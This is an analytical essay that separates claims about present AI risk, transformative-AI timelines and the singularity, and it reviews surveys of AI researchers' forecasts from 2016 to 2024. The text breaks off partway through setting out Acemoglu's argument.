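# Current AI risk, transformative AI timelines and the singularity: three claims that are often confused

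## Three claims about AI and how they relate

Debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) cover at least three separate questions. The first is what harm existing systems could do now. The second is when AI will change the world as much as the great economic revolutions of the past did. The third, which is the oldest debate, concerns the technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which technological progress accelerates beyond human prediction or control. Someone who says "the fears are overblown" may be referring to any of the three.

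| Claim | Opposite | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Low-present-risk claim: AI systems in use or under test today pose no serious risk | At least one system in use or under test today poses a serious risk | The present |
| Not-soon claim: transformative AI is unlikely within a stated period, such as ten years | Transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving within that period | The stated period |
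| No-singularity claim: AI progress will never run away into a technological singularity | AI progress will run away into a singularity at some date | No limit |

Each claim depends on how one word is understood. "Serious" could mean a wave of fraud or thousands of deaths, so a system may count as a serious risk under one definition but not the other. "Unlikely" is unclear without a number, since two people can agree on a 15% chance within ten years and one will call that unlikely while the other calls it alarming. "Never" is precise but very strong. No number of years without a singularity can prove that one will never happen, and someone who only thinks a singularity is improbable holds a weaker view.

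### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from a grant-maker's attempt to decide what to fund. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a term for AI that would matter enormously whether or not it resembled a human mind. His short definition is AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a longer one, which a system meets if it fits any of these descriptions:

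- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

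Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effects. Definitions of AGI vary, but in the broad sense it is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Karnofsky used a definition from Wikipedia, under which the machine can perform any intellectual task that a human being can. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding sets a stricter standard, requiring AI to perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human. A system that outperformed most office workers but couldn't match a first-rate mathematician would be AGI in the broad sense but would not meet Vinding's definition, possibly for decades. Two forecasters can therefore give very different dates for AGI only because they define it differently.

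Transformative AI does not have to be AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments. It could speed up science on the scale of the Scientific Revolution while remaining poor at much else. Showing that AGI is far away is therefore not enough to show that transformative AI is far away. It is safer to infer that AGI would be transformative, though Karnofsky calls this likely rather than certain.

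Some writers use "transformative" for a much smaller change, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, according to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*. The claim that transformative AI is not coming soon is harder to defend on that reading, because less is needed to qualify. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky wrote, later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change.

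A person can accept a version of the not-soon claim and still think AI risk is urgent. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10%, with moderate confidence, and at least 1%, with high confidence. If the chance were exactly 10%, transformative AI would probably not arrive in that time, yet the 10% figure was important to his case for giving AI risk the priority he did.

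### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known route to a singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate until it far exceeds human ability. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), set out the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician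 and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), quotes this proviso in full.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, so a sceptic who made the not-soon claim in 1965, that no such machine would be built within thirty-five years, was right. But the argument about what would follow such a machine is conditional on someone building it, so the missed date makes that argument neither stronger nor weaker.

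The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into steps so that an opponent would have to say which one fails:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If so, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, soon after.
3. If so, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, soon after.

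Chalmers qualifies all three steps with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, both deliberately cautious. The not-soon claim challenges only the timing of step 1. Rejecting the conclusion permanently requires either denying that step 1 will ever come true or refuting one of the later steps. Chalmers urged academics to take the singularity seriously, but in the same paper he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades and gave it somewhat better than even odds of arriving before 2100.

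Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. It is a weaker notion than an explosion, because the gains from each round may grow, hold steady or shrink. Vinding quotes a 2010 example from the software engineer Ramez Naam about the chip maker Intel. Intel's engineers design processors using computers, the new processors make those computers faster, and the faster computers take over more of the next design. This feedback loop between the company's product and its own abilities did not cause runaway growth, and Naam observed that Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

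A defender of Good can answer that human engineers were still setting the pace at Intel, and that the explosion begins when machines replace them. Vinding replies that other bottlenecks, including hardware production and energy, would soon limit progress. Researchers use growth equations for self-improvement to try to settle this disagreement, but even a clear answer might not apply to every kind of explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes one driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Proof that better software alone cannot cause an explosion would not rule out the other two types. Those would probably be slower, since it takes longer to build a chip factory than to train a model.

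### What people deny when they deny a singularity

The word "singularity" has several meanings, so two people can both deny that one will happen and still disagree about everything else. Chalmers separates a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics rule out the very strict version. The objection that nothing grows for ever refutes only that version.

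Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a different division, into three schools. "Accelerating change", which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth curves, so arrival dates are predictable. "Event horizon", Vinge's school, holds in its strong form that nobody can predict anything after smarter-than-human minds arrive. The "intelligence explosion" school is Good's. The strong forms contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's curve of computer progress to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable and assuming a slower pace than the explosion school expects. So a failed prediction from one of Kurzweil's curves is poor evidence against Good's view.

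The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) co-edited a volume of essays in which supporters and critics of the singularity answered one another. In *The Singularity Controversy*, he complained that it was often unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. In his analysis, every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines three elements. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computation per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, lasting anywhere from a few hours to several decades, beyond which people cannot foresee events. Superintelligence is intelligence so far beyond the human range that ordinary measures of it become meaningless.

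Rejecting any one of the three is enough to reject a singularity, but the implications depend on which one is rejected. Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson sees superintelligence as the next leap in a long cosmic history of growing complexity, no more important than the earlier ones. This view would not reassure someone who fears machines cleverer than people, since it still expects them. Vinding, who rejects acceleration, doubts sudden change but allows that AI could come to dominate the future gradually, over decades or even centuries, with consequences just as large.

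Doubts about superintelligence often rest on arguments about minds. The philosopher John Searle, for instance, held that a machine could copy a brain's behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this issue by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argues that systems that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

Eden's three elements fit recent accounts of the singularity better than the oldest one. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, who saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, thought von Neumann still meant ordinary technical progress. Eden also warns that the word "singularity" covers two scenarios, one about artificial minds and one about enhanced humans. In 1993, Vinge had listed several routes to superhuman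 intelligence: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the human brain.

That list matters for the logic below because it shows that "a singularity requires transformative AI" is an assumption. The assumption is fairly safe here because the no-singularity claim, as stated above, is about AI progress, and runaway AI progress that took the world out of human control would surely count as transformative under Karnofsky's short definition. A singularity caused by gene technology would fall outside all three claims.

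### Which combinations are consistent

If an AI singularity requires transformative AI, and transformative AI does not arrive within ten years, then no singularity will occur in that period, though one could still occur later. Someone who is certain that a singularity will never happen can still expect transformative AI next year, because AI could remake the economy at a pace that people can follow and direct.

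Neither the claim about transformative AI timelines nor the claim about the singularity settles whether current systems are risky. A program can help an attacker break into a hospital's network without being close to AGI. Today's systems could also be harmless even if their successors three years from now are transformative.

Accepting or rejecting each of the three claims gives eight positions. All eight are consistent if the no-singularity claim has no time limit.

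| Low present risk | Not soon (ten years) | No singularity | What the holder expects | Consistent if "no singularity" also means within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Accept | Safe systems now, slow progress, no runaway | Yes |
| Accept | Accept | Reject | Safe systems now, slow progress, a runaway later | No |
| Accept | Reject | Accept | Safe systems now, a transformation soon, no runaway | Yes |
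| Accept | Reject | Reject | Safe systems now, a transformation soon, a runaway | Yes |
| Reject | Accept | Accept | Risky systems now, slow progress, no runaway | Yes |
| Reject | Accept | Reject | Risky systems now, slow progress, a runaway later | No |
| Reject | Reject | Accept | Risky systems now, a transformation soon, no runaway | Yes |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | Risky systems now, a transformation soon, a runaway | Yes |

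When the claims about transformative AI and the singularity cover the same ten years, only six of the eight positions are consistent. The other two would require a singularity in a decade without transformative AI. For the same reason, the chance of an AI singularity within a period cannot exceed the chance of transformative AI within it. Somebody who gives transformative AI a 5% chance by a certain date cannot consistently give a singularity a 20% chance by that date.

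The three claims are logically separate, but one piece of evidence can bear on several of them. If AI systems began to do most of the work of AI research, a reasonable person might expect transformative AI sooner, think an intelligence explosion more likely and worry more about current systems, though each of these changes would need its own argument.

### Bridge premises

A bridge premise is the extra premise, often unstated, that an argument needs to get from one of the three claims to another. For example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, in a remark Karnofsky quotes, compared work on preventing evil AI with work on overpopulation on Mars, and said that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. This is a not-soon claim. A reader who concludes from it that today's AI poses no serious risk is assuming that only the distant kind of AI can do serious harm. Once stated, this bridge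 premise can be tested. A single grave incident with an ordinary system would count against it without affecting Ng's estimate.

Ng himself concluded only that he did not know how to work productively on something so far off. That conclusion also assumes that early work has little value. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) disputes this assumption because safety methods may take even longer to develop than the AI they are for. The survey, written against the sceptics, puts "AI is not risky now" and "the breakthroughs are far off" under one heading, the "Crux of Time Illusion", but the two claims need separate answers. The point about slow safety research is a reply to the second claim and does not show that a system now in use is dangerous.

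People who worry about AI also leave out premises. Vinding has the impression that some who work on AI risk move rather quickly from "AI will dominate the future" to the view that the best work is technical research on fast takeoff. Takeoff speed is how quickly the world changes, or AI improves, after AI reaches a stated level such as AGI. That conclusion requires at least the premise that development will be fast, which doesn't follow from AI dominating the future. Fast development also wouldn't imply that power ends up with one system or a few, since growth could spread across a whole economy of machines.

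### Putting the claims into one estimate

One remedy is to ask the questions in order. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) divided the debate over superintelligence into six nested questions, beginning with whether a superintelligent machine is possible, whether people will build one, and whether the takeoff will be hard or soft. Most of these questions arise only if an earlier one is answered in a particular way. Forecasters can likewise estimate the probability of each answer given the earlier answers it depends on.

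Let H be a catastrophe of some stated kind within a stated period, for example an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. Let A be the arrival of transformative AI within the period, and E an intelligence explosion within it. The expression P(H|A,E) stands for the probability of H given that both A and E occur. Then:

P(H) = P(A) [P(E|A) P(H|A,E) + P(not E|A) P(H|A, not E)] + P(not A) P(H|not A)

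The formula has no term for an explosion without transformative AI, in line with the assumption above. These numbers are illustrative: P(A) = 0.3, P(E|A) = 0.2, P(H|A,E) = 0.2, P(H|A, not E) = 0.05 and P(H|not A) = 0.01.

| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance of catastrophe within it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI with an explosion | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 20% | 1.2% |
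| Transformative AI without an explosion | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 5% | 1.2% |
| No transformative AI in the period | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.1% |

If a critic proves explosions impossible, the total falls to 2.2%. This is a smaller drop than the 1.2 points in the first row, because the 6% of cases that had an explosion become cases of transformative AI without one, which carry their own risk. If instead transformative AI is certain not to arrive within the period, the total is 1%.

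How much each claim matters depends on the inputs. If P(H|A,E) were 0.5, the starting total would be 4.9%, and a proof that explosions are impossible would remove more than half of it. Over a longer period, P(A) might be 0.9, and the total would be 7.3% with the other numbers unchanged, so the not-soon claim is reassuring only for the period it covers. Surveys that ask researchers for arrival dates are evidence about P(A), while arguments about runaway growth are evidence about P(E|A).

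No single term corresponds to the low-present-risk claim. P(H|not A) comes closest, but it covers the whole period, including future systems that are not transformative. Setting it to zero would still leave a total of 2.4%. Many serious harms, such as large-scale fraud or a crippled hospital, are not catastrophes in the sense of H, so someone could put P(H|not A) close to zero and still reject the low-present-risk claim.

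## The 2016 survey dispute and later surveys of AI researchers

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, asked leading researchers when they expected superintelligence. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, who are recognized for significant and sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports in *Etzioni 2016 survey* that 80 Fellows replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% "never".

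Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", although no Fellow had answered a question about threats.

The replies are evidence for a version of the not-soon claim that is about superintelligence rather than transformative AI. Superintelligence is the higher bar, so a Fellow who expected AI on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2030 and superintelligence by 2060 would have ticked the same box as one who expected neither before 2100. The 20 Fellows who ticked "never" also had to deny an intelligence explosion, because an explosion ends in superintelligence. The other 60 could have accepted or denied one, since superintelligence might arrive gradually. The replies are not evidence for or against the low-present-risk claim.

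### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who considered superintelligence a grave danger, was one of the Fellows who chose "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016).

Their first complaint was that Etzioni had tried to refute Bostrom's surveys without asking the same questions. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

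Dafoe and Russell found no conflict between the dates in the two sets of results. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had also named dates over 25 years away, and those dates were for a 50% chance of human-level AI, not superintelligence. Bostrom thought the experts' median forecasts gave too little weight to late arrival, so he was warning about superintelligence while expecting it later than many of his respondents did.

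Etzioni got from the dates to the headline by describing 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", on the assumption that anything more than 25 years away needs no attention now. Dafoe and Russell answered that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can badly underestimate what is feasible, but it can't show that AI researchers were doing so.

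Dafoe and Russell also overreached once, when they suggested that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. A Fellow could choose a date without thinking that superintelligence was bound to happen, and Etzioni had given the Fellows no way to express a probability.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said the key point of his article was that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk. He did not defend the 25-year horizon or explain how answers about dates could be data about a threat.

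### Can a risk more than 25 years away wait?

A person who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within 25 years and a 60% chance of arriving later would probably tick "more than 25 years". But a decision about safety work depends on the chance that superintelligence arrives before the work is finished, which that answer doesn't give. That chance is P(T < D + W), where T is the number of years until superintelligence arrives, D is the number of years before the work starts and W is the number of years it takes.

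In a larger 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues asked researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The blogger Scott Alexander, on Slate Star Codex in 2017, gave their combined forecast as a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2062.

Suppose safety work takes 20 years, a figure chosen only for illustration. If it began in 2016, it would end in 2036, and a straight line between the two forecasts gives a chance of about 21% that the machines would arrive before it was finished. If it began after a 25-year wait, in 2041, it would end in 2061, and the chance would be about 49%. Waiting more than doubles the chance of being unprepared, even though the median date is far beyond Etzioni's horizon.

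Etzioni could make a better case by arguing that delaying safety work would do little harm if clear warning signs appeared well before superintelligence and left enough time to finish the work. Early work might also be wasted if nobody yet knows what the machines will look like. Both points are plausible, but neither follows from a median forecast date.

### The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues

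Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 responses. Unlike Etzioni, they asked separate questions about timelines, an intelligence explosion and harm.

| Subject of the question | Answer | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2062 | Not-soon claim |
| Machines able to do so in every occupation | 50% chance by 2139 | Not-soon claim |
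| Whether the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 29% of respondents put the chance above 60%; 21% chose 41–60%; 50% chose 40% or less | No-singularity claim |
| AI going from human level to far beyond it within two years | Median chance 10% | No-singularity claim, for a fast explosion |
| Dramatically faster technological progress after high-level machine intelligence | Median chance 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 | No-singularity claim, for acceleration only |
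| Extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, such as extinction | Median chance 5% | Harm if such machines arrive |
| Whether Russell's argument about the risk from advanced AI points at an important problem | 70% said it was at least moderately important | Harm if such machines arrive |
| Value of working on that problem now | 63% said less or much less than other problems in the field | Bridge premise about waiting |

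The estimates in the first two rows differ by 77 years, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Alexander regarded the questions as basically the same and concluded that researchers had no firm opinion on the date. People can accurately quote these respondents to support calling AI either near or distant.

The forecasts for individual jobs were puzzling too. Respondents expected AI research to be automated in about 80 years, later than any other listed task, but they expected the automation of all jobs to take around 125. If automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion, the remaining jobs should not take another four decades to automate. Perhaps most respondents expected no explosion, or perhaps they had not connected the two questions.

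Alexander found it strange that so many researchers thought the explosion argument had a reasonable chance of being right when the median respondent gave a two-year leap only a 10% chance. He wondered whether they thought the argument sound but expected nothing to come of it, or didn't know what "intelligence explosion" meant. The two-year limit may explain part of the gap, since the argument could still be right if the leap took fifteen years. Grace and colleagues' results on technological progress fit this reading, as the median respondent thought a dramatic speed-up likely within 30 years but unlikely within two. None of these answers amounts to the no-singularity claim, which has no time limit.

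The last row is the best support for Etzioni here. Most respondents accepted that Russell had identified a real problem, but most also thought that working on it was less valuable at the time than other work in the field. Alexander's charitable interpretation is that they considered the problem plausible but saw little point in starting on it yet. However, when asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 47% said more or much more than it did, and only 11% said less or much less.

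### Alexander's figure of 14%

Alexander wanted to know how many researchers believed that advanced AI might be soon, superintelligent and hostile. He had three figures:

- 50% of researchers gave above-human AI at least a 10% chance within ten years;
- about 40% thought the explosion argument more likely right than wrong;
- 70% thought Russell had pointed to an important problem.

Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14% of researchers holding all three views. Alexander called this a rough estimate and warned that he did not have the individual answers.

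The multiplication is correct only if the views are statistically independent, meaning that a researcher's opinion on one doesn't help predict their opinion on the others. Without that assumption, the share of researchers who hold all three views could be anywhere from zero to 40%. It would be 40% if everyone who accepts the explosion argument also holds the other two views. It could be zero because, out of every 100 researchers, 50 reject the first view, 60 the second and 30 the third, and those 140 rejections are enough for every researcher to reject at least one.

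max(0, 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 − 2) ≤ share holding all three ≤ min(0.5, 0.4, 0.7)

The true share could therefore be anything from 0 to 40%. Even the 40% is partly a guess, because Alexander counted half of the 21% who put the chance at 41–60%. The figure would be 29% if he had counted none of them and 50% if he had counted them all.

This affects the question Alexander asked next. Only 5% of researchers had ranked Russell's problem among the most important in the field, and he asked why so few of the 14% had done so. There is nothing to explain if the true overlap was 5%, but much more to explain than he thought if it was 40%.

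Alexander's first group included any researcher who gave at least a 10% chance within ten years, so the 14% is also not a count of people who rejected the not-soon claim. The formula for P(H) above combines one forecaster's conditional probabilities, not shares of a population, so it doesn't justify his multiplication either.

### The AI Impacts series up to 2024

Grace leads AI Impacts, which has repeated the survey three times. Published figures for the first date in the 2016 and 2022 surveys vary by a year.

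| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2139 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The 2016 and 2022 risk figures come from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

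AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the respondents answered in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio described the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

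Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. That drop doesn't fit the claim, sometimes made by sceptics, that AGI is always about twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an analysis of a small set of past predictions, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. The 2024 answer falls inside that range, but the 2016 answer was far outside it. The drop doesn't show that the 2024 forecast is right, and the same review points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

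These dates are only indirect evidence about the not-soon claim. AI could be transformative long before it can do every task better than people. Machines that can do every task better could also take some time to change the world after they become feasible, and AI Impacts told respondents in 2023 to think about feasibility, not adoption. A single median year also leaves out much of what respondents said. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations and recommends quoting both a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 20% date is more useful than a median to anyone deciding how soon to prepare.

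Between 2023 and 2024, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Support for more safety research reached 72%, up from 47% in 2016.

Yet the respondents disagreed about what to do about it. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% if it kept its current pace. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still want faster progress, perhaps because the expected benefits seem to outweigh the risk or because slowing down seems dangerous in other ways.

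The 2023 survey has some of the information about individual respondents that Alexander lacked. In it, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts noted that nearly half of these optimists also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. That group made up roughly a third of all respondents.

### Dietterich's objection to the risk questions

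Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

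He is right that the conditional questions ask for the chance of harm given that the machines arrive. A researcher who answers 10%, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone will ever build such machines, puts the overall chance of harm from them at 4%. The correction matters because a quarter of Etzioni's respondents had said that superintelligence would never come.

The objection is weaker against the most quoted question from 2023, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. Respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and they were not told to assume anything about high-level machine intelligence. Someone who considered such machines impossible could answer zero. Among 1,321 researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

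That wording also sets no deadline, so a respondent could give a high probability and still expect nothing dangerous for a century. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen.

Grace told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers thought existential risk was a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. AI Impacts added in its methods *FAQ* that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes had produced similar medians in 2023, three of 5% and one of 10%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one loaded phrase created the result, but it doesn't address Dietterich's further concern that most respondents had not carried out a careful risk analysis, since people can give the same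 hasty guess to four questions.

Critics also worried about who chose to respond. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, checked for this and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but this cannot rule out that the more worried people within each group were more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. For example, before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment between 40% and 60%.

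### Concern about nearer harms

Answers to questions about extinction with no deadline are little evidence for or against the claim that present risk is low. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. About 83% of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't conflict with the extinction estimates, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda from day to day.

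In late 2025, MIT researchers asked a panel of 272 specialists about 24 categories of AI risk. The panel judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A very costly wave of cyberattacks could meet this definition without threatening humanity's survival. The panel's answers are a reason not to be complacent about the next few years, and ordinary AI could cause much of the harm they describe. But they are forecasts, and do not establish what systems in use today can do.

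### Field's survey on why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out which beliefs lay behind their views on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had studied the same disagreement in 2023 by bringing sceptics and worried experts together. Field instead asked participants to rate nine statements. One of them, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", was almost exactly Etzioni's bridge premise. In the survey, AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

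About 42% agreed. The statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, so people may have disagreed with it for different reasons. Some may have expected AGI soon, while others may have expected it late but wanted to prepare anyway, as Russell did in 2016.

However, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two percentages add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They could do so consistently if they were thinking of catastrophes that AI could cause without reaching AGI, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The 42% therefore doesn't measure how many experts dismissed catastrophic risk.

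Field also had each participant's answers to several questions, which Alexander lacked. Participants who agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about were somewhat more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was 0.33, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Squaring 0.33 gives about 0.11, so differences on one statement account for only about a tenth of the variation on the other.

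Field argues that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, and an existing interest in AI risk could have led them to the literature. Familiarity with the term had no statistically significant relationship with agreement with the statement about AGI being too far away. Field also gave participants short texts, including one by Russell, but could not show that these changed their opinions. The sample was small, with a response rate of about 10%, and most of the safety researchers in it came from a single fellowship programme.

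Where researchers work may affect their views as much as what they have read. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but differed on when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. If that difference holds more widely, surveys with few company researchers will understate belief in explosive growth across the field. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have professional and financial reasons to believe in rapid progress.

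### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025 AAAI reported another survey, which is often cited for the view that AGI is distant. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Because this is a judgement about one method, it supports the claim that transformative AI isn't coming soon only if researchers also won't find the missing ideas soon, and even then only for AGI.

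A small poll from October 2026 shows that researchers can separate the two issues. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. About 52% said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% said that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% held both opinions. The percentages deserve little weight with so few respondents, but the two opinions are consistent for anyone who expects the breakthrough soon.

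A July 2025 Brookings commentary used the AAAI finding to argue that other AI harms should come first. It accepts that building AGI or superintelligence would be extremely risky while the alignment problem, how to make AI pursue what people intend, remains unsolved. But it calls the prospect remote and infers that there is "still plenty of time" to solve the problem.

Brookings argues more carefully than Etzioni, because it concedes the danger and claims only that people can deal with it later. The argument still works only if the time remaining is longer than alignment research will take, and Brookings estimates neither. Its evidence about the time remaining was partly that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician, which was a judgement about the agents of that summer.

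## The argument that present harms are a reason to set future risks aside

Brookings put other AI harms first because it expected AGI to be far away. Another argument for the same priority is that the harm AI already does is a reason to stop worrying about anything larger. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) made this argument in his Washington Post article *The AI we should fear is already here*.

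Acemoglu, a professor at MIT, pointed out that companies and governments use AI for surveillance, as China does against the Uyghurs. American courts use it in bail and sentencing decisions, where it can reproduce existing biases. It also distorts public debate on social media. He thought the effects on jobs might be the most ominous, and cited his own research, in which firms that increased their use of AI by 1% cut hiring by about 1%. He ended by advising readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

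His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. AI systems in use today do serious harm.
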